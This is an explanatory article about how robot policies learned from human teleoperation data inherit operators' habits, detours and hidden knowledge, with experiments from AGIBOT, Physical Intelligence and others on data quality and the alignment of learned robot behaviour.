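# Alignment properties of robot policies learned from human teleoperation

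## How robots learn from people at the controls

Imitation learning methods train robots on examples of people doing a task. In one of the most common forms, a person, called the operator, steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the robot's camera and joint-sensor readings and the commands it receives. Each recorded performance of a task is called a demonstration. Engineers then train a neural network on the demonstrations to output the same commands when the sensors register a similar scene. The trained network, called a policy, turns what the robot senses, and usually an instruction in words, into actions.

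Operators use judgement as well as hand movements. They notice who is in the room, know that hot tea can burn skin, and would refuse some orders. How much of this judgement the policy learns along with the movements is a question of alignment, the part of AI research concerned with whether systems do what people intend. It depends first on what the computer records and what the training optimises.

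### Recording a demonstration

To teach a robot to move a cup of tea from a kitchen counter to a shelf with someone standing beside it, an operator might wear a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras and hold a controller in each hand. Moving a hand moves the matching robot arm, and a trigger closes the gripper. Other operators sit at a screen with a joystick, or move a small "leader" arm whose joints the robot's arm copies. A mobile humanoid has more moving parts than two hands can steer at once. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), a report on the website of the robot maker AGIBOT, found that operators worked fastest when the headset controlled the base and head, the hand controllers moved the arms, and software worked out the waist's motion.

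At each time step the computer stores an observation and an action. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a general-purpose model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, defines the observation as a set of camera images and the robot's joint configuration. The action is a command for either the joints or the gripper's position. Most of the paper's robots have one camera facing forward and one on each wrist, and run at 50 steps a second, so a twelve-second demonstration yields 600 observation-action pairs. An annotator adds a line of text such as "put the cup on the shelf".

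The action in the file is what the operator commanded, which may differ slightly from what the arm did. The file doesn't include the operator's reasons, so the 600 pairs would look the same whether she slowed down near the bystander because the tea was hot or because her wrist was tired.

### The behaviour cloning objective

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on these pairs. Write $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$, $\ell$ for the instruction, $a_t$ for the operator's action and $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training searches for the parameters that solve

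$$\max_\theta \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell),$$

where the sum runs over every time step of every demonstration. The expression $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action the operator in fact took. A probability of 0.5 contributes about −0.7 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 contributes about −4.6, so training moves probability towards the recorded actions. (For continuous commands, a probability density takes the place of the probability.) Ai and colleagues optimise an approximation to this objective, with some extra inputs beside the instruction.

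Suppose the policy outputs a single best guess for the gripper's position, with a fixed bell curve of uncertainty around it. The log-probability of the recorded command is then, up to constants, the negative of the squared distance between the guess and that command. Training therefore penalizes a guess two centimetres too far left exactly as much as one two centimetres too far right, even if a bystander's face is on the right.

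The simplified policy's second weakness is that it averages differing demonstrations. If half the operators carry the cup past the bystander on one side and half on the other, its best single guess is a path through the middle that no operator took. Ai and colleagues describe this kind of averaging as the likely result of naive training on mixed data. Newer policies can represent several different movements for the same scene, which keeps the two paths separate, but training still rewards them for matching the data.

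The sum includes neither the operator's reasons for acting nor the results of the action. A command that spilled the tea counts as much as one that did not, provided both are in the dataset. A harmful error adds more to the sum than a harmless one only if it departs further from the recorded command. Bystanders can still benefit from the operators' care. If every operator keeps well away from people, a policy that copies them well will probably do so too, at least in similar kitchens. But training treats that care as a pattern in the commands, with no more weight than any other pattern.

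Developers can put some judgement of outcomes back in, most simply by throwing out bad demonstrations. Ai and colleagues instead keep many of them and have annotators score the quality of an episode from 1 to 5 and mark the segments in which the robot made a mistake. These labels are part of the input during training, and when the robot is in use the developers always set quality to 5 and mistake to "false". Their two examples of a mistake are a failed grasp and a wrong subtask. An annotator could presumably mark a near miss with a bystander in the same way, but somebody has to decide that it counts as a mistake. Developers can also follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy based on the robot's own successes and failures.

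### Pretraining, robot data and action chunks

A network trained from scratch only on cup demonstrations will work for cups and little else. Most current developers therefore start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further to output robot actions. The result is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term to RT-2, a model that represents robot actions as text tokens so that it can output them much as it outputs words.

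The vision-language part of π0.7, called the backbone, has about four billion parameters. Ai and colleagues attach a smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement in five steps. Kadam and Parsa note that an untrained action expert can damage what the backbone has already learned. Ai and colleagues guard against this by keeping the expert's error signal out of the backbone, which trains on a simpler encoding of the actions. After training on a broad collection of robots and tasks, the usual next step is fine-tuning, which is more supervised training on demonstrations from a particular robot or for a particular task.

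There is little evidence that the roles divide neatly, with web data supplying common sense and robot data supplying movements. Kadam and Parsa report experiments on π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, in which web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall task success. Data from other robots and other environments mattered more in homes that the robot had never entered. A backbone may produce a correct sentence about scalding tea, but it takes experiments to find out whether that affects the path of the arm.

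VLAs for manipulation usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, and the robot executes part or all of it before the policy uses new camera images. π0.7 predicts 50 steps, which is one second of movement on most of its robots, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them before the next prediction begins. Its training also accounts for delays of up to 240 milliseconds while the network computes. A command can therefore be based on images up to about three quarters of a second old. This hardly matters for the cup, but it may matter for the bystander, who can put a hand on the shelf in that time.

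The policy now controls the robot without the operator. It receives the images, the joint positions and the words "put the cup on the shelf", then outputs an action chunk. It repeats this until the cup is on the shelf or something has gone wrong. Engineers call this run a rollout. Each command affects the next camera images, so small errors can accumulate. According to Kadam and Parsa, action chunks reduce this effect because the policy makes fewer separate predictions.

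### Alignment properties and plain competence

An alignment property of a robot policy affects whether the policy does what its operators and users intend, respects limits they would insist on, and stays correctable, so that people can stop, redirect or retrain it. Competence is the ability to carry out the task at all. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, a paper by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues on a benchmark for physical safety, gives the example of a hot cup of coffee, which nobody should hand to a child. A robot that smoothly hands a child the coffee is competent but has done the wrong thing. Dropping an empty cup on an empty floor, by contrast, is an ordinary grip fault.

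Many real failures are harder to classify because different causes can produce the same behavior. If the robot's forearm bumps the bystander on the way to the shelf, the cameras may have missed her, the arm may have overshot, or the images may have shown her clearly but the demonstrations contained too little about keeping a distance. One partial test is to change what is at stake while keeping the movement the same, for example by replacing an empty cup with a full one, or a person with a coat stand of the same size. If the robot moves identically in both cases, and moves well, its motor skill is not the problem, but its perception still could be. π0.7, for example, works from images of 448 by 448 pixels, which may not show steam over a cup.

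Instructions raise the same difficulty. Ai and colleagues report that when a robot always does the same thing in a given scene in the training data, the trained model will often ignore what the user says and repeat the familiar behaviour. This looks like disobedience to a user, but the cause is the statistics of the dataset. They tested for the problem by telling the robot to put rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of the demonstrations. π0.7 complied far more reliably than its predecessors. This is an improvement in following instructions, though some people might prefer a household robot to question an order to throw away the dishes.

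Developers' headline figures usually mix the two kinds of failure. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, its most capable VLA according to *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that success rates on more than 200 real tasks rose by 30 to 100 per cent over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets from bulk bins into sequenced containers and succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts, though the company did not disclose how many there were. The figure is good evidence of competence, but it would be the same whether the robot dropped brackets in the failed attempts or knocked into a worker.

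### How much data, and from whom

Teleoperation is expensive because every hour of data occupies a robot and a person. Potter (2026) adds in *How to Train Your Robot* that operators often cannot feel the object in the gripper and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of what they record is useful for training. In his account, the great advantage of teleoperation is that the data come from the robot that will use them, so they match what that robot can do. Companies have therefore filled rooms with people who do nothing but steer robots through tasks to collect demonstrations. Zhou (2026) reports in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* that the industry in China is recruiting large numbers of people for data collection.

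During 2026 the largest collections have come from head-mounted cameras filming people working with their own hands, rather than from teleoperation. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) trains a VLA on such video, with the hand movements labelled as actions. It reports a log-linear relation between the amount of video and the model's error on held-out data, so each doubling of the data reduced the error by the same amount. *Egocentric-100K*, a dataset of manual labour, averages about seven hours of video per worker, which implies some 14,000 workers. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a still larger corpus, Human-1M, of which NVIDIA has released a tenth.

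Dataset sizes require care to compare. Kadam and Parsa complain that developers report training data in incompatible units or give no figure at all. An hour of collection also yields less than an hour of usable demonstration.

| Data | Content | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Episodes from 13 robots of one type | about 130,000 episodes | Kadam and Parsa |
| Open X-Embodiment | Pooled data from 22 types of robot | over 1 million trajectories | Kadam and Parsa |
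| π0 | Teleoperated robot data | about 10,000 hours | Kadam and Parsa |
| Maniformer collection | Real-robot data, over 20,000 tasks | over 200,000 collection hours | Maniformer team |
| EgoScale | First-person human video with action labels | over 20,854 hours | *EgoScale* |
| Egocentric-100K | First-person video of manual labour | 100,405 hours | *Egocentric-100K* |
| Human-1M | First-person video with head and hand tracking | 100,000 hours open, from 1 million | O’Shei |

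Teleoperation is still done on a large scale, since 200,000 hours is a century of one person's labour at 2,000 working hours a year, but its place in training has changed. Human video shows what people do with objects but, as O'Shei points out, it lacks the joint torques, the sense of touch and the motor limits of any particular gripper. Labellerr's *How NVIDIA EgoScale Trains Robots Using Human Hand Movements* describes how that system adapts what it learns from human video to a robot. After long pretraining on the video, the model trains briefly on 50 hours of human data and only four hours of robot data, in which people and robots do the same tabletop tasks under matching cameras. It is then fine-tuned on robot demonstrations of the particular task, in some cases just one.

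Physical Intelligence mixes its sources more evenly. The training data for π0.7 include demonstrations on many robots, open robot datasets, human video, web data, and recordings of earlier policies acting by themselves and of operators taking over from them. With this mix, skills transfer surprisingly well between robots. π0.7 folded laundry on a pair of industrial arms for which its developers had collected no laundry data. Its success rate matched that of experienced operators attempting the task on that robot for the first time. Those operators had an average of 375 hours of experience, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026).

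This matters for alignment because the industrial arms are longer and much heavier than the ones the operators used for their demonstrations, and a movement past a bystander that is harmless with a light arm may cause harm with a heavy one. Human video has a similar problem, since it can show contact that is acceptable between people but that a robot should not copy, such as brushing a friend's shoulder while reaching for a shelf. If teleoperation supplies only the last few hours of training, the robot probably has to learn most of what is specific to its conduct around people from those hours, which a handful of operators may record. These operators need not work for the developer. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers in a trial programme upload data and fine-tune its models for their own robots, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page advertises adaptation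 to any two-armed robot within a few hours.

### Language models that direct a library of skills

A general-purpose language model can also direct a robot without a VLA. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid through a small library of skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. The robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen and stores what it has seen. The model then chooses a skill and a target, receives a report on the result, and chooses again. In the two published tasks, the robot tidied a kitchen and fetched medicine from a drawer out of view, with no training specific to that kitchen.

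In the example of the cup and the shelf, this arrangement separates the decision from the movement. The language model could postpone the task until the bystander has stepped aside, and it could give its reason in words, which a behaviour-cloned policy does not ordinarily do. Google DeepMind uses a similar division but keeps a VLA for the movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a reasoning model that orchestrates tasks. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, a model of this kind followed the overall workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands. If the skills come from demonstrations, the robot still carries out even a sound decision with movements learned from an operator.

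## Operators' habits and shortcuts in the learned behaviour

Some of an operator's movements only help her cope with the equipment. If the video in her headset lags, for example, she may carry a cup past the shelf, wait for the picture to catch up, and bring the cup back. The cup still reaches the shelf, so the demonstration counts as a success and the overshoot goes into the training data. If the robot learns the overshoot, that is a small alignment failure, because nobody wanted it to. This failure is convenient to study because engineers can measure the overshoot in centimetres, which they cannot do with a trait like caution.

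### How the equipment changes the movement

Teleoperation is a loop. The operator moves her hand, the robot follows, the camera image travels back to her, and she corrects. AGIBOT's *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* models the delay in this loop as

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{ctrl}} + T_{\text{proc}} + \max_{i} T_i + T_{\text{video}}.$$

$T_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the time a command takes to reach the robot, $T_{\text{proc}}$ is the processing delay, $T_i$ is the time body part $i$ takes to respond, and $T_{\text{video}}$ is the time the image takes to come back. The maximum runs over the body parts the task needs, since the slowest one holds up the others. An extra 100 milliseconds in the gripper adds about 200 milliseconds to every pick-and-place, because the arm has to wait for the gripper to close and again for it to open.

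The AGIBOT team measured how delay affects operators in simulation, with ten trials per condition. Without added delay, operators needed about 13 seconds on average to bring the gripper to a target two centimetres across. They needed 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds of added delay and about 62 seconds with 800 milliseconds. They overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and reversed. Once the total delay fell below about 100 milliseconds, further reductions helped little. Developers can easily overlook smoothing filters as a source of delay, because some run in less than a hundredth of a millisecond but make the motion lag by more than 200 milliseconds at certain frequencies.

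Limited reach has a similar result. The team used computer models of 25 two-armed robots to check which positions an arm could reach and at how many angles it could hold a tool there. In a vertical slice through the shoulder, humanoid arms reached 55% of positions but managed on average only 41% of the angles. Arms mounted on a table reached 91% of positions and managed 75% of the angles. An operator whose robot can touch a cup but can't turn the gripper towards its handle has to shift the robot's waist or base, or approach by a roundabout route.

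Awkward controls also add pauses. Operators took a median of 35.7 seconds to pick an object off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot when they had to drive every part of the body in turn with the hand controllers, but 16.7 seconds when the headset and software took over part of the work. Stiff control causes trouble when the robot touches fixed objects. A stiffly controlled arm pushes toward the exact commanded position even when it is holding a door handle that can only move in an arc, so the operator has to readjust repeatedly. Compliant control, which lets the arm yield to the door, raised an experienced operator's success rate from 83.3% to 100% over 30 trials and cut the peak force on a representative run from 120.5 newtons to 34.6.

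Fatigue may also affect demonstrations. Headset users reported discomfort after 19 minutes on average, against 62 minutes for flat-screen users. The AGIBOT team ran nine sessions per device and excluded the two shortest headset sessions, of three and eight minutes, as outliers. Including them lowers the headset average to just under 16 minutes. Tired operators plausibly pause more and steer less precisely, but the team did not measure how demonstrations change as operators tire, so the size of the effect is unknown.

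### Why imitation preserves wasted motion

The training data represents a pause as ordinary observation-action pairs. At 50 steps a second, an operator who waits one second for the headset video adds 50 examples in which the correct action is to stay still. The policy has no headset, so it doesn't need to wait, but the training objective rewards it for reproducing the pause.

An experiment with LEGO bricks separates the effect of wasted motion in the data from the effect of the learning method. In *Learning Where it Matters* (Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a robot collected its own data for pressing one brick onto another. It replayed a single hand-guided demonstration until contact, then took a random action 80% of the time and otherwise headed straight for the goal. An imitation policy trained on the 375 successful episodes out of 500 succeeded in only 20% of trials. The same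 imitation method reached 84% when trained on data collected without random actions. Offline reinforcement learning, which also learns from recorded episodes but credits actions according to the reward that followed, reached 94% when trained on the data with random actions, including the failed episodes.

Random actions only roughly approximate an operator's unsteady movements. Still, the comparison shows that wasted motion harms imitation learning, though not every learning method. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy each stray movement in a successful episode, and removing the failed episodes did not fix this.

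### AGIBOT's detour experiment

The AGIBOT team tested a more realistic version in November 2026. In the task, a robot's right arm picks up and places a block, then its left arm does the same. The team fine-tuned four copies of the π0.5 model on 100 demonstrations each. One set contained only clean demonstrations. In the other three, demonstrations with pauses and detours replaced 20, 50 or 80 of the clean ones. The demonstrations with pauses and detours had wrist paths 33% longer on average than the clean ones and about 1.8 times the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. They also had 1.6 pauses longer than 0.3 seconds per demonstration, compared with 1.1 in the clean ones.

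| Measure | Measured in | 0% detours | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path (m) | Demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path (m) | Rollouts | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Joint jerk (rad/s³) | Demonstrations | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Joint jerk (rad/s³) | Rollouts | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Velocity mismatch between action chunks | Rollouts | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
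| Time to final release (s) | Rollouts | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

To see how much of a habit the policy kept, divide the growth in the rollouts by the growth in the demonstrations. From 0% to 80% detours, the demonstrated wrist path grew by 0.215 metres and the policy's by 0.194 metres (the table rounds both), so

$$\frac{0.194}{0.215} \approx 0.90, \qquad \text{and for jerk} \qquad \frac{4.21 - 3.23}{5.46 - 3.29} = \frac{0.98}{2.17} \approx 0.45.$$

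The policy smoothed out more than half of the added roughness but still took the detours. A plausible reason is that jerks come at slightly different moments in each demonstration and partly cancel, whereas a detour moves the arm to a place it then has to return from. The ratios describe only the added motion. Even the policy trained on clean data moved the arm 11 centimetres further than its demonstrations did, so some of the wasted motion comes from the policy itself.

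Operators' pauses to wait for the video transferred less directly, and can become jerky motion in the learned behaviour. The number of brief slowdowns in the rollouts did not rise steadily with the share of detours, but the robot changed speed more often, with 19.1 speed peaks per metre of path compared with 10.8 for the clean policy. It also reversed direction 10.0 times, compared with 3.2.

The AGIBOT team offers a conjecture about where the stutter comes from. The policy plans in action chunks, and at each boundary the velocity of the new chunk may differ from that of the old one. The team measured this mismatch as

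$$\frac{|v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}|}{|v_{\text{old}}|},$$

which rose from 0.36 to 0.78. If some demonstrations pause at a point where others keep moving, the same camera image goes with both standing still and moving on. One chunk may then follow the first pattern and the next chunk the second. The team presents this as an idea to test. It does fit the results at 20% detours, where jerk had hardly changed but the mismatch had already risen to 0.58 and the task took 3.3 seconds longer.

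With 80% detours the task took 29% longer than with none. A success rate would not show any of this, because a block that arrives by a detour counts the same as one that arrives directly, and the team reports no success rates for the four models. The experiment covers one task and one base model, so the 90% figure may not hold elsewhere. The results do agree with what operators notice. In October 2026 the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 published *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, which interviews five people who collect robot data. One of them, a 26-year-old operator in Beijing, sometimes closes the gripper on nothing by accident, and says the resulting model's gripper twitches too. When colleagues hold the arms a little high at the start, the robot learns to start a little high as well.

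### When slower demonstrations teach better

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, found that deliberate demonstrations were better for teaching than quick, smooth ones for tasks that end in a tight fit, such as putting the cap on a pen. In the deliberate demonstrations, operators moved normally until they were close to contact, then slowed down and made small corrections. They sometimes approached off-centre on purpose and then recovered.

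In fluent demonstrations of the pen task, about 90% of the recorded time steps show the arm crossing free space. Let $\alpha$ be the share of time steps spent on the final fitting. Behaviour cloning weights all steps equally, so the training error splits into

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{transport}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fitting}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a tenth of the weight falls on the part where an error of a few millimetres can jam the cap. The rest falls on the easy part, where a centimetre of error does no harm. Deliberate demonstrations raised $\alpha$ to about 0.5.

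The paper's overview gives success rates of 35% for fluent and 75% for deliberate demonstrations on the pen task. These figures need caution because neither is possible with the 15 trials reported in the detailed results. There, the team's own model capped the pen in 4 of 15 trials (26.7%) after fluent training and 7 of 15 (46.7%) after deliberate training. Both sets of figures still show higher success with deliberate data, as do π0.5's results on the two hardest tasks, putting a coin into a safe and opening a lock. On those, it succeeded in 10% of trials with fluent data and 36.7% with deliberate data.

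More weight on the fitting phase explains only part of the gain. Liu and colleagues also trained on the fluent data but sampled the fitting phase more often, so that it counted for about as many time steps per demonstration (88) as in the deliberate set (95). On the two hardest tasks, this brought π0.5 to 20%, well short of the 36.7% it reached with the deliberate set. Repeating the same frames can't add situations that the fluent operators never got into. If an operator always arrives exactly over the pen, the demonstrations contain no example of what to do from three millimetres to the left, and the policy's own errors will soon take it there.

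This also explains how the result fits with AGIBOT's. In both experiments the policy learned the extra movements. AGIBOT's detours didn't help it because they compensated for problems that only the operator had, whereas the corrections near the pen respond to an error that the policy will make itself and can observe. AGIBOT similarly recommends keeping movements that serve the task, such as going round an obstacle or leaning over to find a hidden block, and removing those caused by joint limits, awkward controls or delay. Neither team tried both kinds of slow demonstration on the same task, so this explanation is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

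The distinction is hard to apply. An operator who hesitates over the pen because her video lags may leave a recording very similar to that of an operator who slows down to teach. A filter based only on duration and smoothness would discard both recordings, along with that of an operator who paused because someone walked past.

### Novice and experienced operators

Even with good equipment, a policy's success can depend on who recorded its training data. Hausdörfer and colleagues had an experienced operator and a novice with only a couple of practice attempts record the same two tasks. They then trained the same kind of policy on each person's data and tested it 50 times per task. For LEGO stacking, the policy succeeded in 60% of trials when trained on the experienced operator's data and 22% when trained on the novice's. For pushing a box into a tightly packed shelf, the figures were 38% and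 34%, a difference of two trials that could easily be chance.

The novice's worse LEGO data reflected how the novice moved, not how often the novice failed. Across the tasks, the novice took 27 seconds per episode against the experienced operator's 24, varied more in speed, and often solved the same task in different ways. The novice failed 27 times while collecting the LEGO data and the experienced operator 30 times, so a supervisor who counted only successful episodes would have rated the novice slightly higher. The researchers excluded the failed episodes from both datasets, and the novice's was the larger, with 42,000 time steps against 33,000.

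With one person at each level, the experiment can't separate inexperience from personal style, but AGIBOT's logs show that operators change a great deal with practice. Novices tend to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators overlap the movements. Six operators who worked continuously on screens increased their output from 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. Staff turnover therefore matters for the data. A 22-year-old worker in Shanxi province told 钛媒体 that many colleagues left after two weeks, and that the company had cut training while expecting newcomers to perform like skilled workers after a day. If that is common among operators of real robots, much of the industry's data comes from people who are still learning.

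### Quotas, pay and working conditions

Shortcuts can also come from the terms of employment. The work is monotonous. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes a robot operator in San Francisco who may spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee and who mentions discomfort from the repetition. According to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026), one Shanghai start-up reportedly employs hundreds of young people who wear headsets and exoskeletons to train robots.

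Workers interviewed by 钛媒体 describe their incentives in more detail. The worker in Shanxi earned 120 yuan for an eight-hour day shift. He had to produce at least three hours of accepted recordings a day with a pass rate of 85%, and those with the most accepted hours each month received a bonus. Reviewers rejected clips with poor lighting, unclear images or improper movements, but he says some sloppy movements still got through, which left room for slacking. A woman in Chongqing who films herself making beds has to record three to four hours a day, which takes about 50 clips, and she loses part of her bonus if she falls short.

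A quota in accepted minutes gives operators no reason to take the shorter path, since slow minutes count as much as efficient ones. A quota in completed episodes would reward hurrying through the last few millimetres, the part Liu and colleagues' policies most needed in their training data. Neither quota rewards an operator for waiting until a colleague has moved out of the way, unless the review criteria include this.

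There is little direct evidence that any of this reaches a trained robot, only a few people's accounts. The clearest ones come from workers who do not steer robots. The man in Shanxi held a gripper in each hand and did the housework himself, and the woman in Chongqing wears a camera on her head. The Beijing operator receives basic pay plus a performance bonus, but the article doesn't explain how her employer calculates the bonus. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers paid operators under different rules, trained policies on the resulting data and compared the policies. Such an experiment would cost little by the standards of the field, and companies that employ hundreds of operators probably have much of the data already.

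### Remedies

The most direct remedy is a better interface, since an operator who sees the robot without delay has less to correct. The gains in speed and contact force are well documented for the tasks that AGIBOT tried, but the team has not yet trained policies on data from the different interfaces and lists this comparison as future work. Speed also involves a trade-off with comfort, because the quickest arrangement for moving the whole body depends on a headset, the display that people tolerate for the shortest time.

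Another approach automates movements that are awkward for the operator. In *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues, 2026), operators could start helper routines with a button or a spoken command. One routine locks the angle of the gripper, another returns the arm to a stored viewpoint, and another unscrews a cap by turning the wrist through several rotations, which a human arm can't do. The recording includes when the operator started the routine, so the policy learns an extra output that triggers it. Once triggered, the routine controls the robot until it finishes.

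The policy with the trigger removed the cap in 14 of 21 rollouts (67%), and the policy without it did so in 8 of 21 (38%). Both trained on the same demonstrations, which operators had made using the helper routines, so the comparison measures the value of the learned trigger, not the benefit to the operator. When the policy without the trigger failed, it turned the cap once or twice and then pulled, because a closed cap and a cap turned once look almost the same on camera. On two other tasks the policies differed by only one or two rollouts, and Van Haastregt and colleagues consider all three tests too small for a significance test.

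Their simulations are larger, with 1,500 episodes per condition, and include a comparison with unassisted demonstrations. In a task where the robot fits a nut over a peg, the success rate rose from 37.2% to 53.1% with the routines and their trigger. It fell to 29.7% when the policy had to copy the routine's movements without a trigger, so a cleaner movement is not always easier to imitate. The triggers misfired in 20% of episodes on this task and 7% on another; for example, the robot started to carry a mug that the gripper was not holding. The routines do not adjust to new camera images as they run, so a robot that used them near people would need a separate way to stop.

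Hausdörfer and colleagues go further and remove the operator from the delicate part of the task. Conventional motion planning brings the object to the point of contact, and a policy learned from the robot's own attempts does the insertion. Over four tasks, this method succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 37% for the best policy trained from start to finish on an experienced operator's demonstrations. It also reduced maximum contact forces by 49% on average. The method needs a fixed scene for practice and a goal that the robot can check by measuring a position. These requirements suit assembly well, but a robot can't check whether it is behaving considerately towards a bystander by measuring a position.

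Where operators remain, quick feedback might improve their habits. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, built a system that reviews each demonstration as soon as it ends. It measures how often the commands come close to their limits, how jerky the motion is, how often the gripper opens and closes, and how much of the time the robot stands still. A vision-language model estimates progress through the task, and a language model then writes advice for the next attempt. In a test on 100 recorded episodes, the system caught 24 of 28 failures and raised two false alarms. It took 43 seconds per episode, or about 20 when it started during the recording, while an expert reviewer took 15.

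The trial with operators was very small, with only three novices, and only one of them received feedback on the task that all three performed. That person succeeded in 86.7% of 30 attempts, against 66.7% and 53.3% for the others. The difference may be due to the feedback or to the person. The reported quality scores can't show which, because they come from the same system that gave the advice, and the researchers did not train a policy on the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues recommend slowing down over a pen cap, but the system's measure of standing still could lead it to advise operators against this. The system sets its thresholds for each task from expert demonstrations, so its advice depends largely on whether those experts moved fluently or deliberately.

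Finally, developers can select demonstrations after collection. Narayanan and colleagues describe two recent methods. SCIZOR removes individual steps that add little, by predicting progress through the task and by filtering out near-duplicates. CUPID ranks whole demonstrations by their effect on the trained policy's performance. It estimates this effect with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less, without retraining the model.

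Ranking by influence is attractive here because it scores a demonstration by its effect on the policy's performance rather than by how it looks. A slow correction that helps the policy recover could score higher than a smooth demonstration that teaches it nothing. However, the ranking depends on how performance is measured. If the measure is the success rate, a detour that never causes a failure does not lower a demonstration's score, so there is no basis for removing it. Filtering by progress would probably catch the detour, but it might also cut the seconds in which an operator held the tea still while someone passed, since the cup came no closer to the shelf.

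## When the operator knows what the robot cannot see

An operator standing beside the robot can see things that its cameras do not record. She might reach left for a block behind a box, while the robot's images show only the box. The recording then contains a correct action without the information that made it correct. AGIBOT's *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* calls this an observation mismatch. Unlike a detour caused by slow video, which is visible in the recorded path, this movement has no fault that a reviewer could cut out.

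Because of this mismatch, a robot can also learn habits that no longer serve a purpose. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who moves around an obstacle that the robot cannot sense. The robot learns the detour and makes it even when there is no obstacle.

### Why the policy averages over what it cannot see

Write $o$ for what the robot observes, $u$ for the hidden variable and $\pi^*(a \mid o, u)$ for the operator's way of acting when she knows both. The best that a cloned policy can do is

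$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_u p(u \mid o)\, \pi^*(a \mid o, u),$$

where $p(u \mid o)$ is the probability of each value of the hidden variable given the observation. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that this average minimises the imitation loss, provided the network can represent any policy over its inputs. A better network therefore only comes closer to the average.

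Take a robot with two arms and a block that lies out of view, on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. The operator knows where it is and always uses the nearer arm. The formula gives

$$\pi(\text{left} \mid o) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A policy that gives the left arm probability $p$ scores an average of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log p + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$ per choice, which is highest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A thousand more demonstrations from the same cameras would make the estimate of $p$ more precise, but the best value would still be $\tfrac{1}{2}$. A policy that can represent several movements will reach decisively with one arm, but it will choose the wrong arm half the time.

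Imitation can do worse than the best available guess. If the block is on the right in 80% of the demonstrations, a policy that samples from the learned probabilities uses the right arm 80% of the time and chooses correctly in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. Always using the right arm would be correct in 80% of cases.

Weihs and colleagues construct a harsher case with four doors. One opens only with a code and hides a reward of 1. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 and the other two hide a penalty of 2 each, and the good door changes from episode to episode. An expert who knows the good door opens it at once. Her imitator picks one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. An agent that doesn't know the good door does best by working out the code and taking the smaller reward, but the expert never does this, so it doesn't appear in the data. For a robot,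 the equivalent of working out the code is often looking first or asking someone, and an operator who already knows the answer has no reason to do either.

### AGIBOT's hidden-block experiment

The AGIBOT team tested the two-armed case on a real robot. A block lay outside the robot's initial field of view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand and place it. The team collected demonstrations in three ways, fine-tuned the π0.5 model on them and ran 30 trials per condition.

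| How the operator chose the hand | Correct arm | Pick-and-place success |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the scene and saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Shared the robot's view but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look, then chose | 100% | 60% |

The policies trained without a search chose an arm about as well as a coin toss, as the formula predicts. Searching outperformed the shared view alone by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27 to 64).

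The middle row matters most for how companies collect data. Limiting the operator to the robot's camera views does not fully solve the problem, because she can still act on what she remembers, and the policy has no access to her memory. She has to search for the block during the demonstration, so that it appears in the images before she makes the choice. The policy then learns to lean as well as to reach. It may also need to keep earlier images, because the block can leave the view again when the robot straightens up.

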